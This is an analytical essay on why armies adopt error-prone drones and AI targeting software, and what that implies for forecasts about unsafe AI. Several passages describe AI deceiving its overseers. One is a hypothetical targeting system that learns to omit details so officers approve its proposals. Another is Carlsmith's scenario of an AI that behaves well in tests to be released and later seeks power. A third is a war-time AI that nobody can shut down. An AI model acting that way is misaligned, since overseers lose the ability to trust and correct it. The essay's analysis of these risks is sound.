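# Why unreliable autonomous weapons are adopted, and what that implies for forecasts about unsafe AI

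## Autonomy in weapons and the kinds of error it makes

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Landmines fit this definition, as do some guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Most systems in the news are less autonomous. Armed forces in Ukraine, Gaza, Iran and elsewhere have used drones that steer themselves on the final approach to a target a pilot has picked, and software that suggests targets for an officer to approve. These forces used both kinds of system knowing that the systems make mistakes.

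One prediction about artificial intelligence in general, the reliability forecast, is that poor reliability or safety will stop or greatly limit the deployment of flawed AI. Whether this is right depends on whether people will use a system they know fails often. Armed forces have already had to decide whether to use flawed systems, so their choices are evidence about the forecast.

Weapons that fail often can fail in very different ways, though. A drone may crash in a field when it loses its radio link, or it may fly correctly but hit the wrong house. Which of these failures can happen depends mostly on which parts of the attack people have automated.

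### The stages of an attack

Attacking a lorry parked under trees behind a front line takes five steps. Someone has to notice that something is there, then identify it as a lorry and not a shed, as military and not a farmer's, and as the enemy's and not their own. The third step is the decision to attack this lorry now, rather than another target or nothing. A weapon then has to approach the lorry and, finally, strike it. The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) manual on joint targeting divides the process slightly differently, into find, fix, track, target and engage, with tracking as a separate step because the target may move.

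Identifying a target is different from deciding to attack it. Automatic target recognition software scans an area for signs of interest, classifies what it finds (a vehicle, a person, a building) and then tracks it, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers. A drone can recognise a tank and leave the decision to attack to its pilot.

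Legal and military definitions of autonomy usually depend on who chooses the target. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may find and rank potential targets, time the shot and home in by itself, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may also select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as any tank of a certain model.

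That proviso is harder to apply than it looks. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the software chose those targets.

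The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, classes much the same weapons as autonomous but bases its definition on their sensors. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an autonomous weapon applies force when sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. Such a weapon does not need AI, and the ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, whereas the American directive excludes them.

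States have been working on their own wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts meeting under a United Nations weapons convention, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a United Nations meeting.

### Which stages a machine performs

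The same five stages look different in each of the systems that matter here.

| System | Finding and identifying | Choosing | Approaching | Striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted FPV drone | People, through video | Pilot or commander | Pilot | Pilot |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | People, sometimes with software help | Pilot or commander | Pilot, then software | Software |
| One-way attack drone sent to coordinates | People, before launch | People, before launch | Software | Software |
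| Targeting software | Software | Software proposes, a person approves | A separate weapon | A separate weapon |
| Autonomous weapon | Software | Software, within limits people set beforehand | Software | Software |

An FPV ("first-person-view") drone is small and cheap, and its pilot flies it through a live video feed, usually straight into the target. This is hard because the pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, and CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, which make a moving car difficult to hit. Hills or buildings can block the drone's radio link, and jamming, which is radio interference, can cut that link or the drone's satellite navigation. Russian units place portable jammers with a range of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so the pilot tends to lose the drone just as it closes in.

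Terminal guidance addresses that problem with onboard software that steers the drone over the last stretch, even when the link is gone. CSIS describes how this works in the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission to enable targeting, then flies towards the target area while watching the video and signal quality. If jamming sets in, a cruise-control mode holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through it. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The software flies the drone in, though the pilot can still nudge its course if the link survives. In a rival product from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square closes around the target. One algorithm follows the target, another handles the flight, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Because the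 pilot can lock on from outside the jammer's reach, losing the link matters much less. The system is semi-autonomous because a person still finds, identifies and chooses the target.

A one-way attack drone has a longer range and explodes at its destination, and the human work comes earlier. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian one-way attack drone, told CSIS that he receives a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages, with satellite imagery and the positions of air defences. Routes for such long-range drones usually have more than a thousand waypoints. Some of the drones have a computer that compares the view below with stored satellite and terrain data, so they can find their way without satellite navigation. The Lyutyi's final approach is still mainly manual. A simpler drone just flies to its coordinates and explodes, even if the lorry it was sent to hit has left or a bus has parked there, because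 it cannot detect the change.

Targeting software is at the other end of the sequence. It sifts data and proposes people or places to strike. An officer then approves or refuses, and a separate weapon carries out any strike. Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, was software of this kind. The ICRC does not consider such a tool an autonomous weapon where a human makes the decision, and treats it as a separate category with its own dangers.

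Only a fully autonomous weapon performs all five stages. The Israeli Harpy, which Just Security dates to the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radar emitters, and a working radar is a fairly unambiguous target. The Russian V2U, a more recent drone, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. According to the ICRC, existing autonomous weapons mostly attack missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, usually with a person watching who can intervene.

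Companies tend to automate weapons one function at a time. The Fourth Law's founder told CSIS that the company's plan starts with terminal guidance, followed by automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without GPS, and finally automatic take-off and landing. The pilot would eventually only launch the drone and mark a point on a map. Automatic targeting is the step at which software could start choosing the target.

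### Four kinds of error

The American directive defines failure broadly, as any loss of intended function, whether the cause is a coding error, a human mistake, jamming or an enemy decoy. This definition suits engineers but is less useful for working out who gets hurt. For that, it helps to separate four kinds of error: failing to arrive, missing, striking the wrong thing and proposing the wrong target.

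When a drone fails to reach its target, the side that launched it bears most of the harm, although an armed drone that comes down in a village may also hurt people there. The pilot may crash, or the drone may lose its link behind a hill or to a jammer, which quite often belongs to the pilot's own side. The unit then has to send another drone, and the infantry who were counting on the strike go without it. Terminal guidance helps only if the drone gets close enough to lock on. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) complained that crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target.

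A miss happens later, when the drone reaches the right target but hits it in the wrong place or lands beside it. CSIS reports that drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the software will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin, so the tank may be damaged rather than destroyed. Again the attacker bears most of the loss, unless the target is in a street, where a few metres can decide whether the blast reaches a nearby home. A hit rate (the share of launched weapons that strike the intended target) also depends on whether glancing blows count as hits, so readers need to know what was counted to interpret it.

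Striking the wrong thing is an error of identification or tracking. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The only loss was Russia's drone. Both armies use inflatable tanks to make the enemy waste weapons in the same way. But a weapon can also hit a family car or a friendly patrol, and harm civilians or the attacker's own soldiers. The directive uses the term "unintended engagement" for the use of force on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target.

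People also make this error without software. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had flagged contradictions between the reports, but he still argues that a human should make the decision in close combat. Even if one disagrees with him about that, his story shows that soldiers' error rate is not zero, so a fair assessment of a machine would compare how often it and soldiers make the same mistakes under the same conditions.

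The hardest error to notice is software proposing the wrong target. Suppose software marks a man as a militant because his phone moved between the same addresses as a militant's phone. An officer approves the strike, and the missile hits where it was aimed, so the strike succeeds by every technical measure. The man and whoever was near him are harmed, but the armed force may never find out about the error, because no drone was lost and the missile didn't miss. The officer's approval is the only check on the software's choice of target, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, weakens that check.

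So the user suffers from some of these errors immediately and may barely be affected by others. U.S. policy does not require zero error. The Department of Defense says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and that it does not mean never attacking.

### Unreliable and misaligned systems

All of these errors can make a system unreliable, meaning it often fails at its intended task, whatever the cause. Misalignment is a different fault, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.

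A drone model that regularly loses its target, as the Lancet-3 did over the debris pile, is unreliable. Its makers built the software to follow the vehicle, but it did this badly. There is no reason to think it had any other goal.

Misalignment could arise if a company trained targeting software by rewarding it each time an officer approved a proposal. The company wants correct targets, but training might produce software that pursues approval instead, for example by leaving out details that would make an officer hesitate. While officers have time to check every file against other sources, they refuse wrong proposals, so the software does best by proposing correct targets. It passes its tests and could run for months without a fault. In a hurried headquarters, officers can't check every file and approve some wrong proposals. The software then often proposes wrong targets, which makes it unreliable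 as well as misaligned.

Detecting unreliability requires different evidence from detecting aims that differ from the users' own. Counting misses will expose an unreliable drone fairly quickly, but it will not expose software with different aims if the software has so far behaved as its users wanted.

### What counts as deployment

"Deployment" is as ambiguous a word as "failure". The American directive uses "fielding" to mean making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. In Ukraine that distinction is blurred, because developers test their products by attacking the enemy with them. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian start-up announced in May 2025 that its GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries two FPV drones, had flown its first autonomous missions in a trial against Russian targets.

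Deployment is better treated as a range from trial use to mass use. In trial use, a few crews try the system, often with the developer close by and sometimes in combat. In the middle of the range, ordinary units receive it and use it in regular operations. In mass use, commanders plan around it and factories produce it in quantity. The Institute for the Study of War drew this distinction in June 2025, when it judged that Russia and Ukraine were fielding some limited AI capabilities on drones but had not deployed them at scale. A single use of a flawed system is weak evidence about whether an army will buy it in bulk.

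Some countries have formal rules for moving to greater autonomy in weapons, though these are looser than many people suppose. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the United States does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons outside certain defensive roles, before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. In June 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive.

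An armed force can deploy a machine without using all its capabilities. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can perform a whole mission by itself, but Just Security notes that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. One therefore can't tell from the number of Altius drones in service how often they are allowed to choose their own targets.

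## The arguments for and against expecting poor reliability to limit deployment

People who expect poor reliability to hold back dangerous AI disagree about who will restrain it. Some expect voters and governments to do so, others expect military commanders to, and others expect it from the companies and institutions that would have to adopt the systems. A war can provide good evidence about one of these groups and almost none about another.

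### Voters and governments

In 2023 the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that alignment could become "the binding constraint" on deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In his scenario, a company builds AGI but can't use it because too few people are confident that it is safe. He asked readers whether anyone would let them deploy a system with, say, a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, or one that most people believed carried that risk.

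His main precedent was the covid pandemic. In February 2020 he and others despaired that society was ignoring the virus, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He expected the response to AI to be as intense and probably as clumsy. He saw early signs of it in 2023, when the misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made the front page of the New York Times and polls found majority support for regulating AI somewhat like medicines.

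The argument holds even if the system never visibly fails. Developers align models largely by having people judge their output, and nobody can properly judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated to follow. The safety of a superhuman system might therefore stay ambiguous until very late, and Aschenbrenner doubted that the public would accept "probably" safe. He qualified this by noting that alignment would still be worth a great deal of money if this barrier to deployment appeared in only half of possible futures.

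Readers who replied to the essay accepted many of its points but were less confident of its conclusion. One objected that markets reward companies for systems that seem to do what users want, which would prevent embarrassing chatbots but do little about a system that behaves well only until it has more power. Another answered that Aschenbrenner was also counting on governments, the press and industry standards, which might demand better tests than customers would. A third gave about even odds that alignment becomes the binding constraint. This commenter expected ordinary training to get better at suppressing any misbehaviour that developers can measure, and saw only a 25 percent chance that glaring failures would force developers to solve the harder problem. The commenter added that Covid had made people more worried about laboratory leaks, yet plenty of research that makes viruses more dangerous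 continued.

Governments have since moved partly in the other direction. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how officials and AI companies have used the fear of losing a race to justify loosening safety rules. He considers this a mistake even on national security grounds. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it never became law, so the episode gives some support to both Abiri's view and Aschenbrenner's.

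Drones are weak evidence about this version of the forecast. Aschenbrenner's mechanism starts when people fear for their own lives, and a drone that hits the wrong lorry in enemy territory doesn't usually threaten the voters whose government sent it.

### Military commanders

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, made the military argument in March 2026. He told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do. Unreliable or unsafe weapons "by definition don't work well", he said, and the commanders and operators who depend on them may die as a result. He also thinks armed forces are fairly conservative about weapons. He is not very worried about an unreliable American drone swarm causing chaos, though he allows that other militaries might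 be different.

The difficulty of testing AI also slows its adoption. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), an article mostly about nuclear weapons, Horowitz reports that the American military hesitates to adopt AI in critical systems partly because it may be unable to validate them fully. Large language models are especially hard to test, and he agrees with the AI company Anthropic that they are not ready for use in autonomous weapons.

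But Horowitz's standard is that a weapon is ready if it is at least as good as existing weapons. A drone with terminal guidance that misses half the time meets this standard if jamming makes the piloted version miss more often. Horowitz told Schneider that autonomy in the last stretch of flight becomes an absolute necessity for armies that fight under heavy jamming. Wanting weapons that work can therefore lead a commander to adopt an unreliable one when the alternatives are worse.

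His argument also treats reliability and safety as nearly the same thing. For the crew they often are, since a drone that explodes at launch is both useless and dangerous. But a missile can be reliable and still be unsafe for people near the target, as when it accurately hits a man whom software wrongly marked as a militant.

Horowitz qualifies the claim himself. In the nuclear article, he argues that new technologies often go through a "hype period" in which users overestimate a system and stop looking for its errors. Later, people can come to distrust a system that works. States that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have little reason to take risks with AI, but a state that fears losing its leadership in a first strike might consider automating its early-warning system. He worries most about senior leaders who rely on AI dashboards, because the training and procedures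 that discipline soldiers in the field don't necessarily apply to them.

This version of the forecast is the easiest to check against current wars. It predicts that armies will reject weapons that often fail, or at least keep them in trial use until they improve, unless their existing weapons are worse.

### Companies and institutions

The third group of sceptics expects flawed AI to spread slowly because organisations change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products on them, and adopting those products. New methods can arrive quickly, but adoption takes longer because people have to change how they work, which took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the whole layout around production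 lines, and the gains did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

Progress is slower still where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving yields better data, but that took over two decades because developers couldn't safely put many unreliable cars on the road at once. Narayanan and Kapoor call the underlying problem a "capability-reliability gap". They predict that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", and that a system will have to work reliably in less important jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips,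 its owner would shut it down long before it could run a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving companies. Waymo has deployed its cars cautiously and leads the others on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla has also been aggressive, and in 2025 it was facing lawsuits and regulators, with no clear outcome. Four companies are a small sample, but Narayanan and Kapoor plausibly argue that poor safety contributed to the failures at Cruise and Uber.

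Narayanan and Kapoor also give counterexamples. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies raced to the bottom on safety because workers and customers bore the losses from accidents. Regulation ended those races by making the companies pay. Social media companies have escaped much of this pressure, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that if a person has to approve every action of an AI system, in most cases either the approval will become a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor will win.

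Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, which they think has dynamics of its own. Their argument about countries shows why. They see little reason for governments to race each other into careless adoption, since accidents mostly hurt the country that has them. Their example is nuclear power, which local fears hobbled in many countries and which never set off anything like the arms race in nuclear weapons. But a weapon's accidents mostly hurt other people, because its user sends it to where they live. Armies' acceptance of error-prone drones therefore doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, although it does show how much that argument depends on who gets hurt.

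Their position has since developed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, this gap matters for weapons too, because it is much easier to verify that a weapon hit a vehicle than that a man was correctly put on a target list.

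These arguments do not guarantee that unsafe AI will stay unused. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient and treat alignment as only one defence among several. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, likewise bases its forecast about jobs on slow diffusion and its argument about misuse on resilience. Citing slow diffusion as a reason to relax about safety therefore goes further than Kapoor and colleagues do.

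### Systems that pass their tests

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of the reliability forecast but still expects dangerous deployments. He points out that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed up, people wouldn't fly, so they wouldn't be dying in crashes all the time. Robots that killed the family cat would be hard to sell. Failures also cost companies money. After the crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing had an estimated $20 billion in direct costs and lost tens of billions more in cancelled orders. So Carlsmith doesn't expect anyone to deliberately deploy an obviously useless system.

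He is worried about useful AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans, understand their own situation, and would seek power in unintended ways under some of the conditions they meet after release. Developers may not see the power-seeking beforehand because tests can't cover every situation, particularly if the world is changing fast and the developers don't understand how the system works inside. A capable system may also behave well in tests to get released, since release would give it more influence.

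In Carlsmith's analysis, the decision to deploy depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose. They might gain profit, power, prestige, cures for diseases or the ability to keep up with a competitor, and they can get some of these even if the system misbehaves later. Many of the losses fall on other people, as with carbon emissions, so deploying can be rational for the decision-makers but terrible for everyone else.

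Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with a thought experiment about chimpanzees whom scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans. The chimps will design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about people and would take power if that got them more of both. During a pandemic, people would face enormous pressure to let the chimps work on a vaccine. Politicians and generals who refused their help would lose to those who accepted it. Carlsmith thinks some people would take the risk even if everyone knew about it.

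The risk also grows with the number of developers who face this choice. If twenty developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did so would be about 64 percent. Carlsmith notes that real developers' chances are not independent, because the same discovery could make all their systems easier to align. He is also cautious about inferring poor safety from competition alone. Pharmaceutical companies compete hard and gain a lot from being first, yet regulation, liability and market forces seem to have prevented a race to the bottom on drug safety.

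Carlsmith grants at the outset that visible faults limit deployment, and his argument doesn't require anyone to tolerate them. If armies do tolerate them, that limit is weaker than it seems, at least in war. It stops useless systems, but a weapon can fail most of the time and still be useful. Armies' tolerance of visible faults would still be weak evidence about whether developers can detect a system that hides its aims, which is the harder half of his argument.

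### Racing against a rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument from competition mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

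A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but cutting safety is an effective way to win when µ is small.

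Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and both choose the same safety level s. Each then wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/µ. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(2e). The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(2e), or zero if µ is 2e or more.

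The result changes if the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. The stronger team wins, and the stronger of two teams has an average capability of 2µ/3. If both capabilities are public, the safety level depends on the gap between them, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the weaker team would have to lower its own to s − Δ, which isn't worth doing as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e). The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e. The average gap is µ/3.

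The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams when µ is low, with two worked examples.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster | µ = 0.5, e = 1 | µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | µ/(2e) | 1 − µ/(2e) | 75% | 50% |
| Their own capability | x/(e + 1) | 1 − 2µ/(3(e + 1)) | 83% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(3e) | 83% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More information raises it compared with complete ignorance, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. More teams usually raise it too. With five teams instead of two, the 75 percent figure in the table becomes 90 percent.

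In this model, a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else. The teams can't shift any of the harm onto outsiders, but they still cut safety because holding back might let a rival win. Making developers bear all the harm their accidents cause would therefore not be enough to stop the race.

The percentages depend on strong assumptions, so they are not forecasts. In the model, the first team to finish wins the only prize, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and nobody gets a second try. There are no regulators or customers. The teams settle into an equilibrium without making any agreement, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements, mergers or greater trust could help.

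Drone warfare partly fits this model. Enmity between armies at war is about at the model's maximum. But armies are not competing for a single prize, and they get many tries. When a drone loses its target, the fault is usually discovered the same day, and the maker can fix the software before the next batch. The model fits better where a side has to commit to a system before it can observe the important failures.

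### Pressure in smaller wars

Most writing about AI races concerns the United States and China. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider other conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. They suggest that such wars could make people more likely to lose control of an advanced AI system. A government short of time and soldiers may deploy a capable system before anyone has aligned it properly, especially if it expects the enemy to do the same. By deployment they mean building AI into functions such as military command, logistics and intelligence, which is much broader than using a drone with an onboard chip.

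Long wars also weaken institutions. A ministry that has lost many of its staff may replace them with an AI system that has access to secret information or the power to issue orders. Kempkey and colleagues think this is most likely in fragile states with long conflicts. If the system misbehaved, outsiders might not notice or might blame something else, and perhaps nobody would have both the legal authority and the physical access to shut it down.

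Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and decline to quantify it. They say it depends on many conditions. The armed groups and smaller states would need access to AI capable enough to be dangerous. Alignment would have to reduce speed or performance, because otherwise there would be no reason to skip it. Leaders would have to fear losing the war more than they fear a misaligned system. Smaller wars also may not add much pressure beyond the ordinary competition to develop AI, and war might make leaders more cautious, since a system that fails at the wrong moment can lose a battle.

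Kempkey and colleagues leave open whether decision-makers at war prefer predictable systems or more capable ones. Existing drones and targeting software can help answer that, even though they are far less capable than the AI that worries Kempkey and colleagues. If commanders regularly choose the less predictable system, poor reliability limits deployment less than Horowitz's argument suggests. If they choose it only when the alternative is a drone that jamming will bring down, that conclusion applies to a narrower set of cases.

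### A rule for comparing the arguments

A simple decision rule, which none of these authors proposes in this form, makes it easier to see where they disagree. Suppose an army or a company uses a system if

pV − c − qH

is greater than the value of its best alternative. Here p is the chance that the system succeeds, V is the value of success, and c is the cost of using it (unrelated to the c in the race model). The chance of a harmful error is q, and H is the part of that harm that the user bears. The alternative may be another weapon, a later version of the same system, or doing nothing.

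A hypothetical drone costs 2 units and succeeds one time in five against a target worth 100 units. Before counting any harm, each launch is worth 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 18 units. If one launch in fifty kills bystanders, and the army bears the full harm, which it counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 20 units per launch. Each launch is then worth −2 units, so the army is better off not launching. If the army bears only a tenth of the harm, the expected loss is 2 units and each launch is worth 16, so it launches even though the drone is no more reliable.

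A low success rate alone doesn't determine whether a system is worth using. If the user bears no harm and has no useful alternative, the system is worth using whenever its success rate p is greater than c/V. In this example c/V is 2 percent, so the drone could fail 49 times out of 50 and still break even. A decent alternative raises the required success rate, and jamming lowers it again by making the alternative worse.

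Each argument relies mainly on certain terms.

| Argument | Main terms | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | H | Voters and governments make the developer answer for the harm, or forbid use |
| Horowitz | p and H | Weapons that fail lose battles and endanger their own crews |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | p, c and H | Errors ruin the product, reorganising is expensive, and regulation makes the company pay for accidents |
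| Carlsmith | V, q and H | The system is very useful, tests understate its dangers, and outsiders bear much of the harm |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Best alternative | Holding back may let a hostile rival win |
| Kempkey and colleagues | c and best alternative | Safety work takes time, and waiting may mean defeat |

The rule omits some important factors. An army that obeys the laws of war treats certain attacks as forbidden, however favorable the calculation. Officers may also follow orders or habits without making any such calculation.

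It also depends on the user's estimates of p and q, which may be wrong. Users can correct a mistaken p fairly soon by counting hits, but a mistaken q can last much longer because the people who could report the error are often dead or on the other side of the front line. The kind of AI that Carlsmith describes may itself help keep the estimate of q low.

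## Hit rates and costs of drones in Ukraine, with and without AI guidance

A drone's cost per hit is its unit cost divided by its hit rate. Under the decision rule, an army that bears none of the harm from errors and has no better weapon gains from a launch whenever the target is worth more than the cost per hit. Soldiers, officers and researchers have published enough figures from Ukraine to estimate this cost for several kinds of drone, although their definitions of a hit vary.

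### FPV drones without guidance

In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones miss their targets, which implies a hit rate of 20 to 40 percent. The figure doesn't separate losses to jamming from crashes into trees, so it can't show how many of the failures better software would prevent.

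Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV drone team in the Donbas. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports from his own records that 43 percent of sorties were hits, counting a sortie as a hit only if the drone reached the intended target, struck it and exploded. He considers that rate not bad.

The 43 percent success rate excludes missions the team declined because of weather, technical problems or interference. Including them lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 percent, so the team declined roughly 30 to 53 percent of the strikes its commanders requested. The higher rate is better for estimating the cost of drone strikes, because a declined mission doesn't use up a drone, but the lower rate is more relevant to infantry waiting for help.

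Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of sorties. Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about accounted for about 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 percent. In about 10 percent, the drone hit its target but the warhead didn't explode. If these categories don't overlap, about 10 percent of sorties failed because of dead batteries, trees, power lines, or hills that blocked the radio signal. A quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented takeoff, though the crew usually found it before launch and could sometimes fix it with a software update.

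Some drones were lost to jamming because commanders occasionally insisted on flying them when enemy jammers were almost certainly running in the target area. Hit rates therefore depend on how people use drones as well as on how good the drones are.

The vast majority of the team's sorties were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone, had already hit. A damaged vehicle is less likely to drive away, so 43 percent may overstate how often the drones would hit an undamaged target. Fewer than 10 percent of missions achieved something that no other weapon could have done. Jajcay says he would probably advise NATO armies to make sure their troops have mortars and plenty of ammunition instead of buying FPV drones.

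The Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that small drones carrying explosives still cause around 80 percent of battlefield casualties. That figure includes drones that drop bombs and fly home, so the share for FPV drones must be smaller. Even with a low hit rate, drones can cause many casualties if both armies launch enough of them.

### How terminal guidance works and what defeats it

With terminal guidance, a drone does not need its radio link for the last part of the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. It is made by The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company whose lock-on procedure CSIS documented. The pilot selects a target, sees a red flash that confirms the lock, and lets go of the stick. The drone's software then controls the last 500 metres of the flight.

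From then on the drone steers by its own camera. The software has stored what the target looks like and where it was in the last image. It searches near that position in the next image for the best match, measures how far the match is from the drone's heading, and corrects the course. It repeats this until impact. None of these steps uses the radio, so a jammer can blank the pilot's screen without affecting the flight.

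This method works only while each image resembles the previous one. When a lorry drives out of the sun into the shade of trees, it becomes darker, and its edges may no longer stand out from the background. The software can then lose the lorry even though a person could easily follow it. The software can also lose the lorry when branches, netting or smoke briefly cover it. Unless the software predicts where the lorry will reappear, it will start tracking whatever looks most like the lorry.

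Movement makes both problems worse. A vehicle that turns shows the camera a different side, and one that brakes suddenly isn't where the software predicted. If a second vehicle passes close by, it may be a better match than the original target. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 25 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time, a lorry going half as fast travels 250 metres, far enough to reach a wood or a row of houses.

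The Fourth Law's software also has a neural network, trained on hours of combat footage, that recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects. This should help the drone find a target again after losing it, although recognising a vehicle is easier than recognising the particular vehicle the pilot chose.

Guidance also changes who can be harmed when an attack fails. A jammed drone without guidance usually crashes, and the attacker loses a drone. A guided drone flies on, and if jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't correct it or call it off. It may still hit its target, or it may strike the wrong thing. The Lancet that swerved into a pile of debris hurt no one, but the same mistake in a village could kill someone. Hit rates don't show how often guided drones strike the wrong thing.

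### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The Fourth Law has reported that its module raised the hit rate in one brigade from 20 to 80 percent, and called the result preliminary. The company has an interest in publicising its best result, and the brigade may have had easy targets or unusually good pilots. Some Ukrainian soldiers call the technology raw, and the Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War complained that crews struggled to get such drones close enough to lock on.

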